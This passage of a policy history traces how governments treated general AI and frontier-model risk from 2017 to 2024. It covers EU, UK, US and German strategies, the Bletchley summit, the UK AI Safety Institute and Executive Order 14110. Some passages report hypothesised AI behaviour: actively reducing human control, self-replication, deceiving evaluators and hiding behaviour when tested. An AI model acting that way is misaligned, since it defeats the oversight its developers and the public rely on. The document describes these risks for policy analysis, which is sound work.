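The final guidelines of April 2019 retain a shorter passage. It recommends keeping long-term concerns in view because of possible "unknown unknowns", and calls for regular assessments without saying who should make them. General AI and superintelligence now appear only in a footnote, which records that some people consider them examples of such concerns while many others find them unrealistic, without settling the disagreement.

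Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, complained in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* that the guidelines ignored long-term risks. He had helped draft a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never permit, including AI that people could no longer understand or control. According to Metzinger, members from industry and others who wanted a positive vision opposed the list, and the final guidelines contain "critical concerns" instead. The passage on assessments does address long-term risks, but its call to review the subject from time to time is much weaker than a ban on uncontrollable AI would have been.

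In the United States, general AI remained part of research policy. The Trump administration updated the national research plan in June 2019, adding a priority on partnerships with industry and universities. It kept most of the 2016 text, including the passages on general AI as a research goal and on software that improves itself. Seven months later, OMB's draft guidance excluded self-improving AI from its scope as "theoretical". The two positions are compatible, since a government can fund research on something it has no plans to regulate, but the guidance did not mention that the research plan treated the control of such systems as an open problem.

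### What came first instead

Most of the documents dealt with growth, research, data and skills, and then with the ethics of systems already in use.

| Document | Treatment of general AI | Main concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, 2017 | Silence | Research institutes and training |
| Japan, 2017 | Silence | Productivity, health care and mobility |
| European Parliament, 2017 | Weak acknowledgement | Liability for robots |
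| France, Villani, 2018 | Deferral, in dismissive terms | Access to data, jobs, ecology and bias |
| UK, House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, 2018 | Exclusion | Data, explainable systems, skills and health care |
| India, 2018 | Deferral by implication | Five sectors, including farming and education |
| Germany, German Federal Government, 2018 | Exclusion | Research, smaller firms and the world of work |
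| US executive order, 2019 | Silence | American leadership |
| EU expert group, 2019 | Acknowledgement, with dissent | Human oversight, privacy and fairness |
| US research plan, 2019 | Acknowledgement | Research priorities and partnerships |
| US guidance, Vought, 2020 | Exclusion in the draft only | Innovation and fewer barriers to AI |

The German federal government intended to spend about €3 billion on AI by 2025 and to create at least 100 professorships. It also wanted "AI trainers" to contact at least 1,000 companies a year.

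Everitt and colleagues reviewed government policy in May 2018 and concluded that one could say "public policy on AGI does not exist". The policies they found dealt with AI as a whole and consisted of financial incentives and early work on ethical, legal and social issues that might lead to legislation later. As AI safety researchers, they had some motive to find neglect, but the strategies of 2017 and 2018 largely support their conclusion. They were too pessimistic about the United States. They reported that the Trump administration had abandoned Obama's efforts and turned mainly to military spending, but the 2019 research plan shows that part of those efforts survived.

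### How good were the reasons?

Where officials gave reasons, they usually cited long timelines, the danger of hype, or the urgency of present harms. Each had something behind it.

Expert surveys suggested that general AI was decades away. Everitt and colleagues list a survey of 21 people at a 2009 conference on general AI, whose median date for superhuman AI was 2045. In a larger survey, the medians for different groups of experts fell between 2040 and 2050. In another, 352 researchers who had presented at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015 gave a median date of 2061 for machines doing every task better than human workers. Germany's spending plan ended in 2025, 15 years before the earliest of these medians, and the government had promised to revise the strategy in 2020, so a minister could reasonably have left general AI to a later edition.

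It was also unclear what a rule about general AI would have required. A regulator can ask a bank why its software refused someone a loan and check the answer. But in 2018 there was no general AI to inspect, and no accepted way to test whether such a system would be safe.

The worry about hype came from experience, especially in Britain. The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence noted that some experts in the 1960s had promised machine intelligence "within a generation". In 1973 Sir James Lighthill, reviewing the field for a research council, correctly doubted that general-purpose AI would arrive in the twentieth century. A decade later the government put £200 million into the £350 million Alvey Programme for computing research, including AI, but the programme failed to make British firms more competitive. Witnesses told the committee that alarming stories could turn the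 public against AI, as had happened with genetically modified crops. Sarah O'Connor of the *Financial Times* said that putting robots or AI in a headline guaranteed twice as many clicks.

Present harms most deserved officials' attention. Biased hiring programs were already harming people, and governments had some idea of how to help, for example by auditing the programs' training data. Such measures would be worthwhile even if nobody ever built general AI.

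These points make a good case for devoting nearly all of an AI strategy to existing systems, but not for leaving general AI out altogether. A median estimate is a poor guide to the earliest date worth preparing for, and Everitt and colleagues noted that individual estimates ran from a few years to never. They compared the problem to earthquakes, since a city may strengthen its buildings even if a serious earthquake is unlikely. A thousandth of Germany's €3 billion, or €3 million, would have paid for a small team to follow the subject for several years. It is hard to believe that such a team would have seriously distracted the government from bias or jobs.

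When the House of Lords debated its AI committee's report in November 2018, the astronomer Lord Rees said it would be rash to predict the next 20 years. According to Parallel Parliament's record of the debate, *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report)* (2018), the minister replied that Britain should be ready for "a whole range of possibilities" over 20 or 30 years. That was a better principle than relying on a single forecast, but following it would have required somebody to study the less likely possibilities. The UK Government's *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report* (2018), published five months before the debate, had opened with productivity, public trust and access to data.

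Leaving general AI to a later edition also works only if someone then reopens the question. The German Federal Government (2020) presented its update as a response to two years of developments, and set out plans for an AI "ecosystem", a secure data infrastructure and better skills. In February 2021, about eight months after the release of GPT-3, the UK Government's *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021) answered a follow-up report from the Lords. The response again dealt mainly with data, ethics, jobs and skills, although ministers were by then considering advice to write a national AI strategy.

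## Early official acknowledgements of general AI, 2019 to 2022

In September 2021, seven months after that reply to the Lords and 14 months before ChatGPT's release, British ministers published a national AI strategy stating that they took the long-term risk of general AI "seriously". A US commission had discussed general AI in March 2021, mainly as a goal, and from November 2021 the EU's member governments were drafting rules for general-purpose AI. Official documents therefore began to change before ChatGPT, but only in a few places and with hardly any money committed.

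### The OECD's book of 2019

In May 2019 the OECD's members and six other countries adopted AI principles that cover fairness, transparency, safety and similar matters but do not mention general AI. In its book *Artificial Intelligence in Society*, published a month later, the OECD contrasted the narrow systems of the day with a hypothetical general AI that could apply what it had learned across different kinds of thinking. It reported that views varied widely and that experts wanted discussion to be realistic about timescales. The experts agreed, however, that the arrival of general AI, perhaps during this century, would greatly amplify the opportunities and risks that narrow AI was already creating.

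This is a limited acknowledgement, because "amplify" suggests that existing problems would grow, not that new kinds would arise. Biased hiring software, for example, does more harm as more firms use it, and a government can respond by doing more of what it already does, such as ordering firms to correct or withdraw the software. That remedy may no longer work if people lose control of a system. Governments had also signed only the principles, not the book containing this acknowledgement.

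### The US commission

Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018 as a temporary advisory body. Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google, chaired it. According to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021), the commissioners approved their report unanimously and submitted it on 1 March 2021.

In a January draft of its *Final Report* (2021), NSCAI included a paragraph headed "Toward More General Artificial Intelligence". The commission wrote that existing systems had narrow and deep skills, whereas people learn without explicit supervision, apply skills from one task to another and draw on a great deal of common sense. It said researchers disagreed about whether general AI would come from specific breakthroughs or gradual progress, and that success would have an enormous effect on the economy,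 society and security. The commission thought breakthroughs were "decades away and in no way guaranteed", but it wanted the United States to study more human-like systems and work towards building them.

The White House council of 2016 had made much the same forecast and concluded that superintelligence should have little impact on policy, but the commission concluded that the country should pursue general AI anyway. Its paragraph mentions no danger specific to general AI, so a member of Congress could have learned from it that the technology mattered for security, but not that anyone worried about controlling it.

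The commission also gave little support for its forecast. It cited no source for "decades", and its evidence of current work on general AI was two online articles listing companies. Two pages earlier, it had warned that AI was hard to forecast, because five years before, few people would have predicted systems that wrote almost like a person. If the field could surprise experts that much in five years, the commission needed a better reason to be confident about the next twenty. The final report's chapter on the technology, NSCAI's *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, repeats the warning and keeps the heading about more general AI.

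The commission's main recommendations concerned AI that already existed or soon would. It feared that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade, and it wanted the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI quickly. ITPro's *US "unprepared" to defend against AI threats* reports that the commission proposed $40 billion of federal investment, calling it "a modest down payment on future breakthroughs". The commission opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons but wanted one on nuclear launches triggered by AI. According to VentureBeat, it also wanted intelligence agencies to try to automate many tasks fully by 2030, and proposed a Digital Corps and a Digital Service Academy to bring technologists into government. These hiring schemes would have added to policy capacity whether or not general AI was near.

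The commission cared about reliability mainly because unreliable systems would hold back adoption. NSCAI's *Chapter 7*, on confidence in AI systems, argued that if AI often behaved unpredictably, leaders would not adopt it and Congress would not fund it. This is a good reason to test a system that fails visibly, but it gives less protection against one that performs well until it can do serious harm, because such a system would inspire confidence.

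Some of the commission's staff may have thought more about general AI than the report suggests. In *AGI Will Arrive in Three Ways*, Maykish, Bajraktari and colleagues (2024) recalled that many of their team had tracked the subject since their early days with the commission, where Ylli Bajraktari had been executive director. Their recollection is only modest evidence about 2021, because general AI was a much more fashionable subject in Washington by the time they wrote.

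### The British strategy

The UK Government's *National AI Strategy* (2021) is a ten-year plan to make Britain "a global AI superpower". Most of it concerns research, skills, investment and the spread of AI through the economy. General AI comes up in two short passages, one in the introduction and one at the end of the chapter on governance.

In the introductory passage, the government took "the firm stance" that it was critical to watch how the technology evolved, to take the possibility of general AI seriously and to steer AI in a "peaceful, human-aligned direction". Its "first focus", however, would be on systems that already existed. Ministers began by recalling the "AI winters" that followed earlier hype, and promises that had "perpetually remained 'about 20 years away'". They conceded that general AI might seem like science fiction, but wrote that concern about AI safety was "by no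 means restricted to the fringes of the field", citing *Human Compatible*, a book by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, and an article in *Technology Review* on existential risk.

In the later passage, the government wrote that it took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" and the unforeseeable changes this would bring for Britain and the world. A non-aligned system has goals other than those people intended it to have. Nate Soares had described this problem to the White House in 2016.

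British ministers knew the history of failed predictions that the White House council had cited, and they made no forecast of their own, but they did not treat the failures as a reason to ignore the subject. They wrote of "more general AI" as well as full general AI, which covers the systems between narrow and full general AI that the German strategy and the American draft guidance had left out. A government that watches for AI becoming more general can notice a system like GPT-3 without having to decide whether it matches a human mind.

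Ministers wrote, less helpfully, that AI could disrupt the world long before any system "wakes up". The phrase confuses general AI with consciousness, much as the American draft guidance had done.

### What the government promised

The strategy contains several promises about long-term risk. None was legally binding, but some come closer than others to being operative provisions.

| Promise | Who and when | Status |
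|---|---|---|
| Coordinate processes across government to assess long-term AI safety and risks | Office for AI; no date | Operative, because a named office receives a task |
| Establish medium- and long-term "horizon scanning functions" on AI safety | No office named; within 6 to 12 months | Partly operative, because it promises a new function by a deadline |
| Monitor AI progress in a "more precise and timely" way | "The government"; no date | Intention |
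| Consider "narrow and more general AI as a top-level security issue" | Central government with the security services; no date | Intention |
| Work out how to anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks | With security, defence and leading researchers; 12 months and beyond | Intention |
| Use investment powers against "potentially concerning actors" | Ministers, under an existing Act | An existing power |

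The task for the Office for AI, a small unit shared by two departments, is the most substantial of these. The office was to evaluate, among other things, the government's technical expertise and the value of research infrastructure. Assessing existing policy capacity was a sensible first step, but it would not add any. Neither passage on general AI mentions a budget or staff numbers.

The promise to treat AI as a top-level security issue is weaker than it sounds, because officials can "consider" something in a single meeting, and the government did not specify what would follow if they agreed that the issue was serious. A commitment to put general AI in the national risk register, for example, would have been easier to check.

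The deadline for the horizon scanning promised in the UK strategy is uncertain. The web version gives 6 to 12 months, but the version the Government presented to Parliament labels the same row "next 6 months". The promise appears in the summary of actions near the front but not among the ten actions that close the governance chapter.

The investment powers came from the National Security and Investment Act, which Parliament had already passed. The Act lets ministers examine and block takeovers on security grounds. Ministers could use it to stop a hostile state from buying a British AI laboratory, but it would not apply to a laboratory that built a dangerous system under its existing owners.

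The government also listed some of the £2.3 billion it had invested in AI since 2014. The list includes £250 million for an AI laboratory in the health service, another £250 million for connected and self-driving vehicles, and up to £100 million for doctoral training. It has no item for long-term safety. Ministers noted that the list was incomplete, and some of the new doctoral students may have worked on safety, but the strategy would have been the obvious place to mention any programme on general AI.

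### The AI Council's roadmap

The advice to write a national strategy had come from the AI Council, a committee of outside experts that the UK government set up in 2019. The council's *AI Roadmap*, from January 2021, makes 16 recommendations and never mentions general AI, superintelligence or loss of control, so it offers no evidence that the strategy's passages on general AI also came from the council.

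The council's paper comes closest to acknowledging general AI when it calls for planning "for the next 10-50 years" and proposes a "moonshot", an ambitious research programme, on safe, ethical, explainable and reproducible AI. The council justified the moonshot by saying that better methods would speed up the use of AI across many sectors. It also attributed recent advances to increases of a million times or more in training data, network size and computing power. It used this point to argue that the current boom, unlike earlier ones, would last, and did not ask what another millionfold increase might lead to.

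The roadmap influenced the strategy in other ways. In its February reply to the Lords, the UK Government said that the roadmap echoed the committee's call for greater ambition. The strategy's sections on skills, data and the Alan Turing Institute (the national institute for AI) cover many of the same topics as the roadmap.

People may have passed on the concern even though the document did not mention it. The council thanked more than 100 experts for contributing, including Russell and DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and it continued to consult after January. The footnote to Russell's book shows that whoever drafted the passage knew the argument, but it does not show who pressed to include it.

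### General-purpose AI enters the EU drafts

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act would have banned a few uses of AI, such as social scoring by public authorities. It would have allowed "high-risk" uses, including many in employment, education and law enforcement, subject to duties on data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. Chatbots would mostly have had to make clear that they were machines, and most other software would have faced no new duties. A system's category depended largely on its "intended purpose", the use its provider specified, for instance in instructions or advertising.

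Basing duties on a system's intended purpose works well for a program that ranks job applicants, because its maker intends it for recruitment, which is on the high-risk list. But the maker of a large language model may not specify a particular use. One customer might use it to rank applicants, another to mark essays and a third to write birthday poems. The model would have counted as an AI system under the Commission's broad definition, but the high-risk duties would have applied only once somebody gave it a high-risk purpose.

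These duties would then have fallen on the firm that built the recruitment tool. That firm might have ten employees and no access to the model's training data, so it could not check the data for bias or retrain the model. The model's developer could do both but would not have been required to.

Member governments took up the problem in the Council of the EU, where their ministers negotiate legislation. In November 2021, Slovenia, which was chairing the negotiations, added an article to the draft AI Act that came close to exempting "general purpose AI systems". Offering such a system would not by itself bring a company under the Act, and whoever gave the system a regulated purpose would take on the provider's duties.

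France, the next chair, reversed this in May 2022. Its draft would have required developers of general-purpose systems to meet several of the high-risk requirements themselves if customers might use those systems in high-risk ways. The Czech government, which followed, kept the principle but left the Commission to decide later, after a consultation and an impact assessment, how the requirements should apply. A developer could avoid them by ruling out all high-risk uses in its instructions, provided it did so in good faith. Ambassadors approved this text on 18 November 2022, and ministers adopted it on 6 December, six days after the release of ChatGPT.

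The governments were mainly deciding how to divide responsibility between developers and their customers, not addressing general AI. The ministers' definition covers systems meant for widely applicable functions such as speech recognition, translation and answering questions, so a fairly modest translation model could meet it. Yet their draft would have put legal duties on the companies building the most capable models, which the British strategy did not propose despite its concern about non-aligned machines. The final Act, agreed after ChatGPT's release, has separate rules for general-purpose models.

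### The position in November 2022

Among Western governments, Britain acknowledged general AI most clearly. It also had an office responsible for coordinating work on long-term risk, but its AI strategy had given the office no money for this work. Ministers had promised a white paper on regulation for early 2022, but it had not appeared.

The United States had more money for AI than any other Western country. It also had a coordinating body, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Office, which the White House created in January 2021, according to GovCIO Media's *NSCAI Report*. The country's 2019 research plan listed the control of self-improving software as an open problem but did not assign any agency a budget to solve it. The national security commission closed in 2021, so its advice to work towards general AI no longer had the backing of an official body.

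The EU had drafted duties for general-purpose systems, but none were in force, and the drafts did not mention general AI. Germany and Canada were funding AI research under strategies that had excluded general AI or never mentioned it. The UK, the US and the EU had no public body responsible for testing the most capable models for dangerous abilities, and no law requiring developers to submit their models for such tests.

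## The United Kingdom in 2023: from the regulation white paper to the Bletchley summit

The British government published its delayed white paper on AI regulation on 29 March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. The paper mentioned existential risk from general AI only once. By 2 November, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had spoken publicly about losing control of superintelligence, and the government had founded an institute to test the most capable models. By then, 28 countries and the EU had also signed a declaration on catastrophic harm from AI.

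### One sentence in a box

The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) is mainly a plan for existing regulators to oversee AI. Ministers defined AI by its "adaptivity" (it learns from data and may do things its programmers did not foresee) and its "autonomy" (it can make decisions without ongoing human control). They set out five principles, including safety and fairness, for regulators in fields such as health and finance to apply. The principles would have no legal force at first, and the government would not create a new AI regulator. Regulators were to judge how people used AI, not the technology itself, so a clothes shop's chatbot would face lighter rules than a similar one that helped to diagnose patients.

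The white paper's examples of risk include biased credit scoring, deepfake pornography and a chatbot that recommends a dangerous activity. General AI appears only in Box 3.2, which describes a proposed central team for assessing risks that no single regulator covers. The team would let the government monitor "high impact but low probability" risks, such as existential risks from general AI and AI biosecurity risks.

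In 2021 ministers had said that they took the risk from general AI seriously, without estimating its likelihood. In the 2023 white paper they called it improbable and cited no evidence. In the next paragraph they wrote that a pro-innovation approach involves "tolerating a certain degree of risk". They proposed only to monitor the risk, and even that was some way off, because they planned to deliver the first version of the central team's work and a draft register of AI risks a year or more after publication. In the 2021 strategy they had promised horizon scanning on AI safety within 12 months, but eighteen months later they again listed horizon scanning as something to set up.

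The passage on foundation models had more practical importance. Developers train these models on vast amounts of data, and others can adapt them to many tasks, much like the general-purpose systems in the EU drafts. Ministers thought it "premature" to regulate them specifically and feared that giving their developers too much responsibility would hamper innovation. But they also suggested monitoring the computing power used in training, perhaps with a legal duty to report models above a compute threshold, and asked the public for views on measuring compute.

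In the same passage the government cited the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a think tank that works on extreme risks. In its response to the consultation, *Written evidence submitted to DSIT* (2023), CLTR welcomed the recognition that foundation models might need different regulation. It added that "a lot has happened in the world of AI since March", including heightened concern about risks to society as a whole. The consultation closed on 21 June, less than three months after the white paper came out.

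### The taskforce changes its purpose

On 24 April the government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, which would report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the money would go into infrastructure for foundation models and into buying AI for public services, with the first pilots due within six months. Ministers wanted "sovereign" British capabilities and wide adoption. Donelan called safety and reliability "the greatest capability we can develop" because they would give the public and businesses the confidence to adopt AI. The US national security commission had valued reliability for much the same reason in 2021. The announcement does not mention general AI or loss of control.

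In June Sunak chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair the taskforce. Two months earlier Hogarth had published an essay in the *Financial Times* calling for a slowdown in the race to "God-like AI". In the UK government's announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, he linked the job to a planned global summit on AI safety. By September the taskforce had become the Frontier AI Taskforce and was recruiting researchers to evaluate the risks of the most capable models.

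The taskforce's budget was still the £100 million announced in April. But in October, Sunak (2023) described it in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* as "more funding for AI safety than any other country in the world". This was probably an overstatement, since the taskforce had not given up its work on public services. Still, it had changed direction in about five months.

### Frontier AI in the October papers

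In the last week of October the government published a three-part report on AI risk. One part covers generative AI up to 2025, and the UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* describes it as drawing on intelligence assessments. The other two parts, on frontier AI, are *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the summit, and *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), by the Government Office for Science, which advises ministers. Both carry a notice that they are not government policy, so ministers could publish worrying material without committing themselves to act on it.

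Both papers define frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced existing models. The definition excludes narrow systems such as AlphaGo. Its threshold also rises as models improve, so officials could use it without deciding how close any model was to a human mind. The science office applied the definition inconsistently. It wrote that future systems would need better memory, planning and accuracy to "fully meet" it, although the most advanced models at the time met it automatically.

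The science office preferred this term because, it argued, a model's risks come from what it can do and how people use it, not from the number of tasks on which it equals a person, so "a focus on the concept of AGI may not be productive". A model could be far worse than people at running a household and still be dangerously good at breaking into computers. The most serious risks might come before general AI does, so this is a good answer to governments that had set general AI aside because it was decades away.

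#### Misuse and loss of control

The UK government made fairly cautious claims about misuse in the discussion paper. It expected frontier AI to keep lowering the barriers for less skilled attackers, but thought current models gave hackers only limited help because the models often made things up. It also reported that experts disagreed about the size of the biological weapons risk. Studies had shown models giving instructions for acquiring dangerous materials, but had not yet tested whether the models helped more than an ordinary web search.

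The paper covers both passive loss of control, in which people hand over too many decisions to AI systems, and active loss of control, in which a system acts to reduce human control. The active form would require a system that is disposed to act this way, because of a malicious user's instructions or an unintended goal, and able to succeed against countermeasures.

The government reported early signs of some abilities that could help an AI system escape human control. In one online study, 1,500 people wrote about a topic with help from a language model that favoured one side, and afterwards they agreed with that side considerably more often. No system could yet copy itself and survive on the internet unaided, though some could do parts of the task. There was less evidence about whether a more advanced system would try to escape control, and people disagreed about it, though researchers had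 seen many systems pursue unintended goals in the laboratory. The government called catastrophic loss of control "hypothetical and hotly disputed".

The report presented it as possible that frontier AI might pursue its own goals and destroy humanity, but said many experts thought this very unlikely. Some readers took away a stronger message. The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to PM speech on AI* quotes Stuart Armstrong, co-founder of the company Aligned AI, as saying that the report made the "bold claim" that this might happen.

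#### How the papers report disagreement

The discussion paper's eight expert reviewers included Paul Christiano, who had disputed Ed Felten's doubts about an intelligence explosion, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for his scepticism about such predictions. The paper reports that in some surveys of machine learning researchers, the median respondent saw a more than 10 percent chance of human-level AI by 2035. It contrasts this with the view of "many, if not most" other researchers, who did not expect it within 20 years. The two findings are compatible, because someone who gives an event a 10 percent chance does not expect it to happen.

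The science office consulted more than 50 experts, whose estimates of when general AI would arrive ranged from 2025 to 2070, or never. Several experts at the leading laboratories thought some form of it was possible within five to ten years. The office warned that many people predicting its imminent arrival had a commercial interest in the technology, and that companies needed excitement to attract investors. But independent experts generally could not examine the models' inner workings, so the people who knew most about the models were the ones with a stake in their success.

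The UK government's science office found "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future frontier AI, but noted that many experts considered it highly unlikely. This is a weak claim, since it is hard to rule out anything about machines that nobody has built. Neither paper gives the number of experts who held each view, and "many" describes both sides. Still, officials now drew a different conclusion from uncertainty. In 2016, the White House council had cited forecasters' poor record while advising that superintelligence should have little impact on policy. In the discussion paper, the British government concluded that the risks needed more research "regardless of likelihood".

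#### Five scenarios for 2030

Instead of choosing a forecast, the science office wrote five scenarios:

- **Unpredictable advanced AI:** open-source developers combine tools into highly autonomous agents, and terrorist groups try to use them to develop biological weapons.
- **AI disrupts the workforce:** systems that mostly work as intended put many people out of work.
- **AI "Wild West":** many moderately capable systems spread fraud and deception faster than the authorities can respond.
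- **Advanced AI on a knife edge:** a company launches a system that it calls AGI, and the evidence seems to support the claim.
- **AI disappoints:** progress is slow, and investors turn to fusion and quantum computing.

The fourth scenario is the closest to the traditional fear of general AI. The system passes the agreed safety checks, but evaluators cannot tell whether it is hiding something because it recognizes that they are testing it. One of the policy questions the office listed was how to prevent existential risks if society becomes dependent on such a system.

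Policymakers were meant to test their plans against all five scenarios. Retraining for displaced workers, for example, would help greatly in the second but hardly at all against the terrorists in the first. A minister had told the Lords in 2018 that Britain should be ready for "a whole range of possibilities", and officials had now described some of them. The office deliberately left out favourable futures and new government measures, so the scenarios do not show how likely bad outcomes were. It promised a fuller version "shortly", but the full set came out only in April 2025, according to the UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), an update of the exercise.

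### The prime minister's sentence on superintelligence

Sunak spoke at the Royal Society on 26 October. He began with the risks of AI being used for chemical and biological weapons, terrorism and crime. Then he raised the "most unlikely but extreme" possibility, that humans could completely lose control of AI, and used the term "super intelligence" for the kind of system that might cause this. He quoted a statement by AI experts that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

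He immediately added that people did not need to lose sleep over this "right now" and that some experts thought it would never happen. He argued for acting because the possible harm was so large and because the developers themselves had warned of it. He said that only the companies were testing their models, and that governments should not rely on them "marking their own homework".

Yet Sunak did not propose a law. He asked how the government could write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand. That is a reasonable objection to detailed safety standards, which might require the wrong precautions. It is a much weaker objection to a duty to report large training runs or share test results, which is meant to help the government understand. His government had suggested a reporting requirement in March, and the science office had listed one among possible safeguards the day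 before he spoke.

### The Bletchley Declaration

The summit took place on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States, China, India, Brazil, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia, signed the Bletchley Declaration, as did the European Union. Sunak had defended inviting China, arguing that a serious strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers.

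The signatories saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most significant capabilities of frontier models. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also referred cautiously to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning AI systems that do not do what people want. The declaration does not mention general AI, superintelligence or extinction, which probably made it easier for so many governments to sign. Its definition of frontier AI is a little broader than the one in the October papers because it adds narrow systems with dangerous capabilities, which could include a specialized tool for designing proteins.

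The signatories of the Bletchley Declaration agreed to identify risks of shared concern, build a scientific understanding of them, and develop their own policies according to the risks, while accepting that countries might take different approaches. They also agreed to support an international research network and meet again in 2024. They wanted developers to be more open and to test their systems, but they set no tests, deadlines or budgets. The declaration acknowledged the risks without requiring specific action, but it was unusual because both the United States and China accepted the word "catastrophic".

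The discussions went further than the declaration on some points. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* (2023) include a warning that potential benefits do not justify rushing safety testing, and that nobody can withdraw a dangerous open model after its release. The summaries are the chairs' accounts of what participants said and were not binding.

Sunak had proposed an expert panel inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. At the summit, the participating governments agreed to a "State of the Science" report led by Yoshua Bengio, which grew into the International AI Safety Report.

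### The AI Safety Institute

On 2 November the government turned the taskforce's safety team into the AI Safety Institute, with Hogarth as chair. The work on AI in public services stayed with the technology department. In the institute's founding document, the government gave it three jobs: to evaluate advanced AI systems, to do basic research on safety, and to share information with policymakers, companies and the public. The evaluations were to cover four subjects:

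- capabilities that people could misuse, for example in cyberattacks or the development of biological and chemical weapons;
- effects on society, such as bias and misinformation;
- how well a system's safeguards withstand attempts to get round them;
- loss of control, including deception of human operators and self-replication.

The discussion paper distinguishes a model's disposition from its ability, which helps to explain how evaluators could test for loss of control. They can check whether a model is able to copy itself to another computer without first settling whether a future model would be disposed to do so. In 2018 a regulator would have had nothing comparable to examine. But the science office had noted that there were no agreed measures of the riskiest characteristics, so the institute had to develop many of its tests as it went along.

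The institute was not a regulator, would not certify any system as safe, and had no legal power to demand access to a model. On the summit's second day, companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft agreed with a smaller group of governments, which did not include China, that governments should help test new models before and after release. The agreement was voluntary, so a company that gave the institute a model late or withheld it would not be breaking the law.

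### March and November side by side

| | White paper, March 2023 | Position in November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | AI in general, by adaptivity and autonomy | Frontier AI, by comparison with the most advanced models |
| Risk | One mention of existential risk from general AI, as "low probability" | Possible "catastrophic" harm in a declaration by 28 countries and the EU; loss of control as a subject for testing |
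| Institution | Existing regulators and a planned central risk team | An institute that evaluates models |
| Money | About £900 million for computing and £117 million for doctoral training; no listed item for testing models | The taskforce's £100 million, now described as safety funding; a conditional promise to maintain the institute's annual funding until 2030 |
| Law | No new legislation at first | No change |

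Officials considered existential risk improbable in March, and in October Sunak still called loss of control to superintelligence "most unlikely". But in March the government had only proposed adding the danger to a list, and by November it was paying specialists to look for signs of it. This was a considerable increase in policy capacity for seven months, especially as the 2021 strategy had named the same danger and led to very little, though the government's powers over developers did not change.

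### The dispute over the agenda

Critics thought that the government, after first neglecting remote dangers, was now neglecting present ones. In Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit*, experts complained that the summit paid too much attention to speculative catastrophe and too little to harms that AI was already causing. More than 100 trade unions, campaign groups and individuals signed an open letter that called the summit a missed opportunity and said it had shut out the workers and communities most affected by AI. Kamala Harris, the US vice-president, made a similar point in London on the summit's first day. If a faulty algorithm removes an elderly man from his health care plan, she asked, "is that not existential for him?"

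Others objected for different reasons. In the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023), the engineer Lionel Tarassenko argued that extrapolation often does no better than chance, and doubted that there was much to gain from thinking so far ahead. This is a fair warning against relying on forecasts, but the science office had written scenarios because it could not forecast reliably. In *Government*, a comment for the London think tank Institute for Government, Gill and Shepley (2023) wanted ministers to give priority to preparing Britain itself for AI as well as to international risks.

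The government gave its main answer before the summit, in its published introduction to the event. It said that it did not mean to minimize bias, misinformation or job losses, but that existing international efforts and each country's own policies were the best way to deal with them. Its actions gave this some support. The discussion paper has a long section on societal harms, one of the four summit roundtables on risk concerned AI's effects on society, and the institute was to test for bias. A two-day meeting also could not cover everything, and no other international forum was then concentrating on loss of control.

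Britain's own policies weakened the answer. In its white paper, the UK government had reported that many regulators had gaps in AI expertise and that some doubted their legal authority to apply its principles. It had also put off giving those principles legal force. The science office partly supported the critics, writing that tackling current harms would be good preparation for some future ones, and that concentrating on unpredictable risks at the expense of clear near-term ones "would be inefficient".

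## American and European rules for the most capable models, 2023 and 2024

After the Bletchley summit, Britain's new institute still had to ask companies for access to their models, whereas the United States and the European Union imposed legal duties on developers. Two days before the summit opened, President Biden told officials to make developers report on their largest training runs, and in 2024 the EU adopted a law requiring developers to test the most capable models and reduce their risks. Both sets of rules deal with systems that might escape human control, but neither uses the term AGI. Two American advisory documents from 2024 do use it, one recommending that Congress study AGI and the other that it build AGI before China did.

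### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed the order, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on 30 October 2023. Much of it concerns jobs, civil rights, privacy and the government's own use of AI. The part on safety introduces the "dual-use foundation model", which has to meet four conditions:

- Its developer trained it on broad data, generally by self-supervision, in which a model learns by predicting parts of the data from other parts.
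- It has at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.
- People can apply it in a wide range of contexts.
- It performs very well, or would after easy modification, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

The order gives three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; automating powerful cyberattacks; and "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

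In 2016 the White House council called machines that escape human control a long-standing subject of science fiction. In 2023, an ability to deceive its overseers could help qualify a model for a legal category, and nobody had to decide whether the model was as intelligent as a person. Adding safeguards did not exempt a model from the definition, which was sensible because users can sometimes get round them. The condition on parameters is harder to defend because it excluded small models, however dangerous.

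#### The duty to report

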